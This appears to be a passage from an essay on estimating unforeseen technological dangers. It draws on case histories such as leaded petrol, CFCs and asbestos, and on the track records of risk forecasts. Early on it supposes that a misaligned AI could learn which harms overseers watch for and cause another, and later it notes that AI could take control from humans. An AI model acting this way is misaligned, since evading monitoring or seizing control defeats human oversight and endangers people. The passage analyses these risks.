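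An estimate that counts only imagined dangers rises whenever someone describes a new one, even though the danger was already there and the true total hasn't changed. AI can therefore appear to have become more dangerous when only the list has grown. Analysts could avoid this by setting aside some probability for unimagined dangers at the start and drawing on it as new ones are described, but they would have to choose how much to set aside. The paper also describes the opposite error, in which analysts who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underrate the dangers still missing.

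Writers are also likely to keep producing variations on disasters they already know, so Carpenter and colleagues recommend a variety of teams. Unlike moths or lithium, an AI system whose aims conflict with its operators' might learn which harms they have imagined and are watching for, and choose a different one. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some of the scenarios secret from AI systems, although this would also make them harder for people to share and check.

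## Case histories: which technological harms were unforeseen

Historians can use past technologies to check how much harm comes from causes that nobody had listed. For each technology, they can look up when people began to use it, when someone first gave a credible warning, when most experts accepted the proof, and when governments or companies acted. These dates help to show whether a harm was unforeseen or underappreciated. If people with the power to act received a warning and carried on without finding out whether it was true, the harm was known and ignored.

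The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 collection of case histories, has a similar scheme. The agency calls it "ignorance" when nobody knows what kind of harm to expect, and gives two examples: the damage chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer, unforeseen until 1974, and mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, unforeseen until 1959. In many of its other cases, officials or companies plainly ignored warnings. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, adds that people can anticipate a harm without intending it. A doctor who prescribes a painkiller that causes drowsiness doesn't intend the patient to crash a car, but anticipates the risk and warns against driving.

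### Two products of one chemist

Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, developed leaded petrol in the early 1920s and led the team that turned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) into an industrial product in the 1930s. Experts warned about leaded petrol before it went on sale, but nobody warned about CFCs for about forty years.

Midgley found that a compound called tetraethyl lead stopped engines "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites too early. Physicians had known since Roman times that lead damages the mind. In 1922, a year before sales began, the chemistry professor Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang in the air at street level on busy roads. In *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee report that the head of the service then asked whether anyone had considered the public's health. Midgley answered that General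 Motors had given the question serious thought, though it had no experimental data, and that the average street would probably be free of lead.

In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died of lead poisoning within about a week, the first of them after hallucinations and paranoia. Reporters traced more than 300 cases at another plant. The government held a conference on leaded petrol in May 1925 that lasted less than seven hours. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who was also a paid consultant to the company that made the lead additive, replied that 27 months of sales should have been enough to reveal any poisonings. A week earlier he had written privately that he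 agreed with a colleague who wanted lead kept out of the human body, but feared that such restrictions would stop progress.

A committee of scientists then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that wider use and longer exposure might cause harm that such a short study would miss, and it urged the government to keep investigating. The government did not, and for the next forty years the manufacturers ran or paid for all the research on the additive. The United States began to phase it out in the 1970s, partly because lead ruins the catalytic converters that clean a car's exhaust. *Lead in petrol* (1990) reports that, from 1976 on, national surveys showed Americans' blood-lead levels falling along with the use of leaded petrol. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

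Leaded petrol is this section's clearest example of a known danger that was ignored, but experts did not foresee all of the harm. The speakers in 1925 were mostly arguing about clinically recognisable lead poisoning. Researchers later found that amounts too small to cause obvious symptoms impair children's thinking and attention, usually for life. A ban in 1925 would have prevented that harm as well, and it need not have delayed the development of the car. In 1921 Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting on a blend containing 30 per cent alcohol, which also stopped the knocking, though he later denied that any alternative to lead existed.

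CFCs were a safer choice than the refrigerator gases of the 1920s, which could burn, explode or poison the household if they leaked. Their inertness turned out to be the danger, because almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Over decades they drift up into the stratosphere, where the sun's ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom can destroy thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields life on land from ultraviolet light.

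In 1971 the British scientist James Lovelock measured CFCs with a home-made detector as he sailed towards Antarctica. *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Schummer, 2020) recounts that he was using them to trace how air moves between the hemispheres, since nobody imagined they could do any harm. Other researchers were already worried that supersonic aircraft might damage the ozone layer, and the exhaust of the planned Space Shuttle had led them to suspect chlorine as well. In the autumn of 1973 the chemist Sherwood Rowland, who had read Lovelock's results, suggested that his new assistant, Mario Molina, find out what eventually happens to CFCs. They finished in four months without taking any new measurements, because all the data they needed had already been published.

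Most of those data were recent, however. Lovelock's detector had only just made it possible to find gases at a few parts per trillion, and chemists had only recently shown how traces of other substances speed up the destruction of ozone. A careful reviewer in 1935 would have had almost no evidence to work from. The danger went unforeseen for about forty years, and it was probably unforeseeable for most of that time.

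The United States banned CFCs in aerosol sprays in 1978, before anyone had measured the damage (University of Leicester, *Ozone and CFC's*). In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically each spring, and in 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased the gases out. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) notes that scientists had predicted the loss. However, they had expected gradual thinning and did not foresee a deep seasonal hole over one continent. In 1975, a year after Molina and Rowland's warning about ozone, another scientist warned of a second unforeseen effect, that CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, 2021). CFCs had been in use for four decades before researchers had a reason to look for either danger,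 and they then found both within about two years.

### One mineral, several diseases

Large-scale asbestos mining began in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that sharp, glass-like asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a man of 33 who had spent fourteen years in an asbestos factory. The patient told him he was the only one still alive of the ten people who had worked in the room where he started.

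Murray passed this on to a government inquiry in 1906, along with his impression that factories now took considerable trouble over dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases. Gee and Greenberg stress in *Asbestos* that nobody checked the patient's story or examined the other workers at the factory. In 1918 American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. No proper survey appeared until 1930, when two British inspectors published one of 363 workers. A quarter of them had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, as did 66 per cent of those with twenty years' service or more. Rules on dust followed in 1931, and the authorities prosecuted two offenders in the next 37 years.

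The historian Peter Bartrip thinks this kind of account relies too much on hindsight, which can make a few scattered remarks look like a warning. In *Too little too late*, he argues that there was no compelling medical evidence against asbestos, and no sustained call for regulation, until the late 1920s. He is probably right that the evidence of 1906 was too weak to justify a ban, but it was strong enough to justify a visit to the factory, and Deane had already said what kind of mortality statistics would settle the matter. Asbestosis was underappreciated until the late 1920s, and "known and ignored" describes the decades of weak enforcement after 1931 better than the years before.

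Doctors began reporting lung cancer in asbestos workers later, in the 1930s, and in 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that workers with twenty years' exposure had ten times the normal risk. Mesothelioma, a normally very rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, was a worse shock because a few months' exposure seemed enough to cause it. Two doctors in South Africa traced the lives of 47 people with the disease and reported in 1960 that 45 had been in contact with asbestos, some as children playing on waste dumps. The European Environment Agency dates the end of ignorance about this risk to 1959, which fits this study, although Gee and Greenberg mention that doctors had seen mesothelioma alongside asbestos exposure in the 1940s and 1950s.

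Mesothelioma appears on average about forty years after first exposure to asbestos, so it could hardly have been foreseen when mining began. Most experts accepted the link in 1964, yet asbestos imports into the European Union peaked in the mid-1970s, and Britain banned asbestos only in 1999. Gee and Greenberg put the expected toll of asbestos in the EU at 250,000 to 400,000 deaths over the 35 years from about 2000. Much of the harm from mesothelioma therefore came from asbestos sold and installed after most experts had accepted the link. A Dutch study estimated that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands some 34,000 victims.

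The long delay also made a bad argument hard to refute. In every decade, managers could say that the air in their factories was much cleaner than before, and that the sick workers had breathed the dust of the past. Finding out whether the cleaner air was clean enough took another twenty to forty years, and by then the air had improved again, so the next managers could say the same.

Gee and Greenberg observe that controlling asbestos dust to prevent asbestosis would at least have reduced the toll of the diseases that nobody had foreseen. Dust control protected against all of these diseases because the same dust caused them, so nobody had to foresee mesothelioma to prevent it. It would have done nothing about a danger from a different source, such as CFCs.

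### How exactly must someone have described it?

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. At the end of 1960 a Scottish doctor reported nerve damage in patients who had used it for a long time. In November 1961 the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz told the company that the drug appeared to be causing severe malformations in babies, and the company withdrew it in West Germany later that month. The usual estimate is that it injured about 10,000 children or more.

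When thalidomide went on sale, nobody had described its effect on unborn children, but doctors already knew that an infection or a drug during pregnancy could deform a child. The Australian eye doctor Norman Gregg had shown this for German measles in 1941, and a decade later aminopterin, a drug that some women took to end a pregnancy, had the same effect when the pregnancy survived. Frances Kelsey, who held up thalidomide's approval in the United States, had asked the manufacturer for evidence of its safety in pregnancy months before Lenz's warning. The specific danger of thalidomide was unforeseen, but the general danger that a new drug might deform babies was underappreciated, and a test on pregnant animals of the right species could have revealed thalidomide's effect.

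Nuclear winter is also hard to classify as foreseen or unforeseen. From 1945 onwards, people feared that nuclear war could destroy civilisation, but they were thinking mainly of blast and fallout. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated how much smoke would rise from burning cities and forests, and a year later a team that included Carl Sagan modelled how much the smoke would cool the planet. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that people had not been misguided to think nuclear weapons might end humanity, even though they had yet to find the mechanism. Scientists still disagree about how severe the cooling would be, and they cannot settle the question without an actual nuclear war.

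| Harm | First use | First credible warning | Accepted proof | Action | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | 1922 | 1970s | From the 1970s | Known and ignored |
| Asbestosis | 1879 | 1898 | 1930 | 1931, poorly enforced | Underappreciated, later known and ignored |
| Mesothelioma from asbestos | 1879 | 1940s to 1960 | 1964 | 1999 (UK ban) | Unforeseen, later known and ignored |
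| Ozone loss from CFCs | 1930s | 1974 | Late 1980s | 1978 (US sprays), 1987 (treaty) | Unforeseen |
| Birth defects from thalidomide | 1957 | 1961 | 1961–62 | 1961 | Unforeseen for this drug, underappreciated for drugs in general |
| Nuclear winter | 1945 | 1982 | Severity still in dispute | None aimed at it in particular | Route unforeseen, catastrophe anticipated |

About forty years passed before the warning about CFCs, and the treaty followed thirteen years later. Leaded petrol, by contrast, stayed on sale for about fifty years after the warning. Better foresight in the 1920s would have added little to what Henderson told the conference.

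### Mirror bacteria: a danger that joined the list in 2024

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, and life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would have all of them reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that it could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules and might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria would also have trouble attacking it. It might therefore infect people, animals and plants, and spread with little to stop it. The scientists asked that nobody make one unless strong evidence shows it would be safe.

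Sceptics reply that a mirror bacterium would struggle to feed, since most of its food would have the wrong shape. The scientists answer that some nutrients have no left or right form, and that a laboratory could engineer the organism to use others. Nobody can test either claim directly without making a mirror bacterium.

Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs, like the warning about mirror bacteria, combined published findings from several fields and had no accident as evidence. But factories were making more than 800,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs a year by 1974, while the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria estimated that one was at least a decade away. By that estimate, mirror bacteria remain out of reach in 2026, so the danger is still an anticipated one, based on argument. Kate Adamala, one of those 38 scientists, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

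*Wired* had already run an article in 2010 on whether mirror cells might "kill us all", so for fourteen years the danger was underappreciated rather than strictly unforeseen. The new development in 2024 was a detailed analysis and joint warning by people with the relevant expertise.

### What the scientists of 1930 would have missed

Ord asks the same question about existential risks in a thought experiment about the scientists of 1930. He thinks they would have missed nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and AI, which together make up about 86 per cent of the risk that his table assigns to causes people can name.

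That percentage compares the imagined list with Ord's estimates, not with actual events. The hundred years end in 2030, and so far none of the missing dangers has caused an existential catastrophe. An empty list would have been an accurate forecast up to now, though luck may have played a large part, since the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war more than once.

Writers outside the scientific establishment had described two of the missing dangers by 1930. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, and in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, artificial workers exterminate the human race. By a strict definition, these dangers were underappreciated too. But the fiction of the time also featured Martians and death rays, and a scientist in 1930 had no good way to tell which stories to worry about. Bartrip's complaint about hindsight also applies here.

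Ord's table gives higher probabilities for newer dangers, a trend that someone might extrapolate. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, which have always threatened people, add up to about 0.01 per cent. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, which became possible or serious in the twentieth century, add up to 0.3 per cent. AI and engineered pandemics, which depend mostly on technology still to come, add up to about 13 per cent. If newer dangers keep turning out to be worse, the worst may be ones nobody has discovered, and any list of known risks understates the total. The trend can't continue at the same pace, because another increase by a similar factor would take the probability well past 100 per cent, but it could continue more slowly.

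The pattern might also come from how much evidence people have had time to collect. Ord pointed out to Wiblin and colleagues that an asteroid impact might also look like a very plausible end for humanity if humans had not already survived for 2,000 centuries. No comparable record exists for AI, or for machines that nobody has built. If this explanation is right, all new risks look large at first and smaller as people learn more about them.

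If this were the whole explanation, estimates should mostly fall in the years after a danger is discovered. Some have fallen, but others have risen. Ord judged climate change a smaller existential risk in 2024 than in 2020, but he judged nuclear war a larger one. Each new round of evidence on asbestos made the danger look worse, though a collection of disasters is bound to contain cases like that, and a fair count would also include warnings that came to nothing. The objection is also a reason to lower the estimate for AI along with the one for unforeseen dangers, so it doesn't support giving unforeseen dangers attention at AI's expense.

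Perhaps the existing categories are so broad that little remains outside them. Mirror bacteria could be counted under "engineered pandemics", in which case their discovery would not change Ord's entry for unforeseen risks. But a broad category does little to help anyone identify the specific dangers within it. An official in 1930 who had listed "industrial poisons" would have covered both asbestos and leaded petrol without being any closer to stopping either, and would still have missed a non-toxic gas that destroys ozone. Narrower categories, such as "a molecule that jams the machinery of living cells" or "a worldwide loss of the wish to have children", are more useful, but one could keep adding them indefinitely.

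Ord's main reason for not rating unforeseen risks higher was that he expects people to put more effort into protecting themselves by the time new dangers arrive. The dates partly support this expectation. Action on leaded petrol took about fifty years, a treaty on CFCs took thirteen, and scientists raised the alarm over mirror bacteria before anyone could make them. But the last two were easy cases, because industry found workable substitutes for CFCs and nobody was making money from mirror bacteria. A dangerous technology with a large and growing market would be a harder test. The expected protection also depends on people continuing to work at it, so it is no reason to neglect unforeseen dangers.

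Someone could accept that other bad surprises are coming and still give AI priority. If Ord's comparison with orangutans and blackbirds is right, a more intelligent machine could take control of the future from humans, which a new poison or bomb probably could not. If the machine were benevolent, it might also deal with the other dangers, including ones no human would have foreseen. This argument holds only if AI becomes as capable as Ord supposes. As with any argument about unknown dangers, there may also be something even more important than who is in control that no one has thought of yet.

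### How often catastrophes have happened

Jacob Steinhardt, who studies AI at Berkeley, estimated the rate of past catastrophes by counting them, whereas Ord's table contains judgements and the case histories cover only a few events. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, he combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters and found 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1 per cent of the world's population in less than ten years, or about 2 per cent a year. Events that kill ten times as large a share of humanity seem to be about ten times rarer, so he puts the rate for those that kill 10 per cent at 0.2 per cent a year, or about a 5 per cent chance over 25 years.

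The rule cannot hold for extinction. If it did, an event that killed everyone would have a rate of 0.02 per cent a year, or about 2 per cent a century, and a species facing that risk would have had practically no chance of lasting 2,000 centuries. So the count is useful for estimating the risk of disasters on the scale of the worst wars and plagues, but of little use for estimating the risk of extinction. Steinhardt also warns that older events are more likely to be missing from the records. Even if no event has reached the 1 per cent mark since the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961, that does not show that the world has become safer, because at a steady 2 per cent a year, a gap of 65 years would occur about a quarter of the time.

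All 11 events were wars, famines or epidemics. Many technologies have appeared since 1500, and by Steinhardt's count none has caused a catastrophe of this size. He accepts this as a reason for a lower estimate for AI. The count depends on what one calls the cause. For instance, most of the deaths in the European conquest of the Americas came from disease, but ocean-going ships carried the disease there.

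Steinhardt then asked what the past catastrophes had in common. Some involved things that copy themselves and spread among victims with no defences against them, such as germs. Others involved groups of people who worked together to seize land or power. He also looked at the extinction of other species. Predators rarely wipe out their prey, because they starve when it becomes scarce. Humans could hunt a large mammal to extinction while living on other food, and between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago about a third of all mammals disappeared, largely because of people. AI software can copy itself, can adapt quickly and might learn to coordinate in very large groups. Few earlier technologies had even one of these properties, so Steinhardt added 10 percentage points for AI to the 5 per cent base rate. The base rate comes from counting, but the added points are his own judgement, so a reader who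 finds the comparison with germs and hunters unconvincing can reject them and still accept the base rate.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology" and compare it with earlier industrial revolutions, but that comparison is not very reassuring. Farming fed many more people than hunting and gathering did, but for thousands of years it seems to have left most of them shorter-lived and in worse health. In Britain's industrial towns, death rates rose in the middle of the nineteenth century, especially among children, before sewers and clean water brought them down. These two examples were picked because they fit the argument, so they are weak evidence for a general rule, and other inventions, such as vaccines and refrigerators, did good almost from the start. The examples do show that a technology can be normal, and hugely beneficial in the end, and still be bad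 for several generations of the people who live through its arrival. This doesn't change the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, but it does affect how much effort the lesser harms deserve.

### Which harms people remember

The table of cases cannot show what fraction of technological harm is unforeseen, because its rows are not a fair sample.

Harms are recorded only if somebody finds them, and some are much easier to find than others. Thalidomide caused malformations so unusual that a few doctors noticed them within about four years. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, was so rare in unexposed people that a cluster around some mines stood out. The link between asbestos and lung cancer was harder to establish, because smoking was causing more and more lung cancer at the same time. If thalidomide had slightly lowered children's intelligence instead of deforming their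 limbs, it might have stayed on sale for decades, as leaded petrol did. Finding the ozone hole also took some luck. Shanklin (2010), in *Reflections on the ozone hole*, recalls that the measurements at Halley, the Antarctic station where his team found it, were not originally meant to track long-term changes in ozone. Some harms of familiar technologies have presumably never been found, and those would all count as unforeseen.

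The search for early warnings, by contrast, makes past harms look more foreseeable than they were. Once a harm is well known, historians search the archives for the first person who mentioned it, and they often find someone. Nobody does this for harms that never happened, so a remark like Deane's looks more significant than it would among all the other remarks that inspectors made in 1898.

Sources also select cases by the size of the harm. Collections such as *Late lessons* cover cases where the damage was great and the response was late. They can show how warnings fail, but not how often new technologies turn out to be dangerous, because they leave out inventions that did little harm. Steinhardt's threshold, by contrast, excludes some large harms, such as asbestos. Gee and Greenberg's upper estimate of 400,000 asbestos deaths in Europe is less than 0.01 per cent of the world's population,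 spread over decades, so these deaths don't appear in a list of wars, famines and epidemics.

The last filter is survival, since nobody can write the history of a technology that killed everyone. Bostrom's caution about humanity's long record applies here too. The nearest thing to evidence is a disaster that people avoided without knowing it. Joe Farman, who led the team that reported the ozone hole, wrote in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that the world seemed to be escaping through "good fortune rather than good judgement". Bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine does. Crutzen said in his 1995 Nobel lecture that if the chemical industry had happened to develop bromine compounds instead of CFCs, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to work out the cause.

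## Track records: how past forecasts and warnings turned out

Henderson correctly warned that poisoning from leaded petrol would build up too slowly for anyone to notice, while Midgley wrongly thought the average street would probably be free of lead. The scientists who put mirror bacteria at least a decade away were forecasting when a technology would arrive. People who say that experts have a bad record on technology may mean warnings, assurances or arrival dates, and each would change an estimate of AI risk differently. Worried forecasters should lower their estimates if warnings of harm usually fail, and sceptics should raise theirs if assurances usually fail. Mistakes about arrival mainly change estimates of how soon the danger will come.

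### Warnings that came to nothing

While preparing the first volume of *Late lessons*, the European Environment Agency's editors asked industry for cases in which regulators had acted against a danger that turned out not to exist, but received no suitable examples. Hansen and Tickner compiled 88 alleged false alarms for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, their chapter in the second volume (2013), by interviewing experts and searching the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation". They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the risk did not exist.

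| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu, 1976 |

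The other three false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a disease of maize. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with warnings that people wrongly ignored.

The 88 cases are accusations of false alarm, most of them from a handful of books and articles. The list omits warnings that everybody accepts and scares that everybody has forgotten, so four in 88 is not the rate at which warnings fail. The list does show that critics of regulation often call something a false alarm when it isn't one. For example, one of the books behind the list had dismissed the danger of CFCs to the ozone layer.

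The standard of proof also makes false alarms hard to find, because scientists can rarely show that something is harmless. By the time of the study, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had judged only one substance "probably not carcinogenic to humans". A mistaken warning may stay among the disputed cases indefinitely. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and some of the study's verdicts are debatable. It lists the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, for example, though food regulators generally consider it safe.

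Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm also excludes warnings that regulators rejected. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism frightened many British parents out of vaccinating their children, but large studies found no link. Most people would call that a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner don't count it because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. The 11 unregulated cases can't all be added to the four they do count, because the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. This exclusion matters for AI because governments have not acted on most warnings about it.

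The swine flu warning of 1976 was a false alarm that looked reasonable at the time. In January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a virus resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. The outbreak fitted three theories experts then held about when pandemics recur. President Ford decided to vaccinate the entire country, and many of the scientists he consulted thought the vaccine was safe and there was little to lose. The virus never came back, and the vaccine turned out to be less safe than they had thought. By mid-December, doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among the rest. The government stopped the programme after 40 million vaccinations. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the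 head of the programme thought distribution would then take too long.

Hansen and Tickner found that the harm from false alarms had been mainly financial. That may be true of health and environmental regulation, the only field they studied. But a false alarm about Iraq did far more harm than the one that led to warning labels on saccharin. In 2003 the American and British governments warned that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found none after the invasion.

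Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Famines did kill people in that decade, including in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, but nowhere near that many. The world's population kept growing quickly, as Ehrlich expected, from about 3.5 billion in 1968 to 4.4 billion in 1980, but farmers grew much more food by using new varieties of wheat and rice, fertiliser and irrigation. India had started importing the new wheat seed before the book came out, so his warning can't explain why the famines he predicted didn't happen.

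Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. People feared that this "Y2K" bug would cause banks, power grids and air traffic control to fail, and companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars, by common estimates, on finding and fixing it. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, which may well be because the warning led to these repairs.

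Some people call Y2K a false alarm because countries such as Italy and Russia spent much less on repairs and also had few serious failures. Others consider the repairs a success and answer that such countries often relied less on old software, or used products that foreign suppliers had already corrected. In Sheffield, the fault caused an unrepaired hospital computer to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. But no comparable country left its banks and power stations unrepaired, so the size of any disaster that programmers prevented remains a guess. Any count of warnings that came true will leave out those that people acted on in time to prevent the harm.

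### Denials that a technology was possible

Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, tell three of the same stories about scientists who said something was impossible shortly before it happened.

In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. According to Ord, this happened the next morning. In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility", and in 1942 he oversaw the first one. Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew two years later.

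Michael Aird, who also examined Ord's risk estimates, finds all three stories less clear than they seem, partly because of Ord's own footnotes. Szilard may have had his idea more than a day after Rutherford's speech, and he had it partly because the speech annoyed him. Rutherford may even have been trying to keep people from thinking about atomic weapons, in which case he wasn't making a forecast. Szilard also had only an idea at that point, nine years before the first reactor.

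When a colleague asked Fermi what he meant by a remote possibility, he said 10 per cent. This may have been a good forecast, since events with a 10 per cent chance do happen one time in ten, but we would need many more of Fermi's forecasts to know. Most people who hear "remote" will not think of one in ten, so when an expert calls an AI catastrophe remote, it is useful to ask what probability they mean.

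The Wright story depends on Wilbur's recollection in a speech seven years later. His original remark may have reflected a bad mood after a disappointing season of gliding.

Aird's more serious objection is to how Ord and Yudkowsky chose their examples. Suppose scientists have published 10,000 denials of this kind and 99 per cent were correct. Anyone looking for three or four good examples of failure will still find them among the other 100. They would also find them if 99 per cent of the denials had been wrong, so a few examples are little help in estimating how often such denials are wrong. Aird does think the stories are enough to refute the belief that experts are almost certain to be right when they call something impossible, which may be all that Ord and Yudkowsky need in places.

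A defender could reply that flight and nuclear energy would appear on most people's lists of the hundred most important technologies, so leading specialists failed to foresee at least 2 per cent of such technologies shortly before they arrived. The true figure could be much higher, but finding out would require working through the whole list.

The three men were wrong about whether or when a technology would arrive, not about its safety, so their errors are weak evidence of how far to trust an engineer who says that an existing machine is safe. The assurances from Midgley and the asbestos managers are closer to that case, and they proved wrong. CERN's assurance about the Large Hadron Collider has held since 2008. It would be hard to count fairly how often such assurances hold, because most products that their makers call safe cause no known disaster and are rarely written about.

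### Scoring the futurists

A better way to judge long-range forecasts is to choose the forecasters first and then score everything they predicted. Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reported such an attempt in 2022. Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, wanted to know whether forecasts about the distant future deserve any attention. He commissioned a small firm, Arb Research, to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction and had not become famous for being right.

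Arb Research left out the fiction. It collected 475 files containing about a third of the three men's essays, books and interviews, extracted the predictions that involved technology, and had contractors judge whether each had come true and how far it departed from what people expected at the time. These are the results for predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead:

| Writer | All predictions | Technology only | Difficult predictions |
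|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 correct (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, though a crewed expedition would be in preparation. He also expected vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov's forecasts, less so by Clarke's, and thought Heinlein had mostly guessed.

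These percentages exclude 69 predictions that the scorers found ambiguous. If those count as misses, Asimov's score falls to 35 per cent and Clarke's to 40. Most predictions had no date, so Arb Research usually assigned them the average time span of the same author's dated ones. Some verdicts also changed after publication. Heinlein had written that a giant electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent, and the scorers first marked this correct because of autopilots. After a reader objected, one of the people who had collected the data agreed to call it ambiguous.

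Even an undisputed hit rate is hard to interpret, because it depends on how difficult the predictions were. Someone who predicts that the sun will rise is right 100 per cent of the time without showing any skill, whereas correctly naming one in three of the next century's inventions would take exceptional foresight. Karnofsky admits that there is no clear benchmark and that readers have to look at the predictions and judge for themselves.

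A few months later the software engineer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict. He started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored those whose predictions were old enough to check. Patrick Dixon got 10 per cent right, Ray Kurzweil 7 per cent and Michio Kaku 3 per cent. Most of Alvin Toffler's and John Naisbitt's predictions were too vague to score. For contrast, Luu added people whose predictions he remembered as good. Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon and Google, got about half right, and the economist Bryan Caplan got everything right, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions. Luu concedes that choosing from memory could bias this second group.

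Luu thinks most of the futurists failed because they applied one big idea to subjects they knew little about. Kurzweil's idea is that technology improves at an accelerating rate. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year annually within a decade. Luu points out that the real annual increase was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. The people who did better knew their field in depth and tended to learn from their mistakes.

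Kurzweil's record also shows how much depends on the scorer. His admirers credit him with 86 per cent accuracy, which the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis supported with a list of predictions on Wikipedia. Luu scored the same list at 7 per cent. The researcher Stuart Armstrong had volunteers score predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. Of the predictions for 2009, they rated about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false. Of those for 2019, Karnofsky reports that 52 per cent were rated outright false. In *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, Luu disputes Karnofsky's reading of these scores. Karnofsky counted 12 per cent of the 2019 predictions as true, but Luu averages the volunteers' marks for each prediction and finds only 3 true out of 105. Averaging also reduces the number of clearly false predictions to 32, because a prediction that one volunteer marks true and another false ends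 up in the middle.

Karnofsky and Luu also differ over what a forecast is for. Karnofsky argues that a forecast about AI is worth taking seriously if thoughtful people who make bold predictions are right nearly half the time. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener were right about 45 per cent of the time in *The Year 2000* (1967). The researcher Luke Muehlhauser considers them badly overconfident, because he reads them as claiming to be 90 to 95 per cent sure. Karnofsky and Muehlhauser can both be right, because a forecast can be far too confident and still be worth preparing for. Luu is more interested in whether today's forecasters use the methods that failed before, and he finds some of the same optimistic rounding among people who now study the long-term future.

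Most of the futurists' errors were predictions of technology that did not arrive on time, such as moving pavements in the sky or cities on other worlds. People excited about a technology seem to expect it too early, while the stories about Rutherford and Wright describe experts who expected a technology to take longer than it did.

### Forecasts of AI progress

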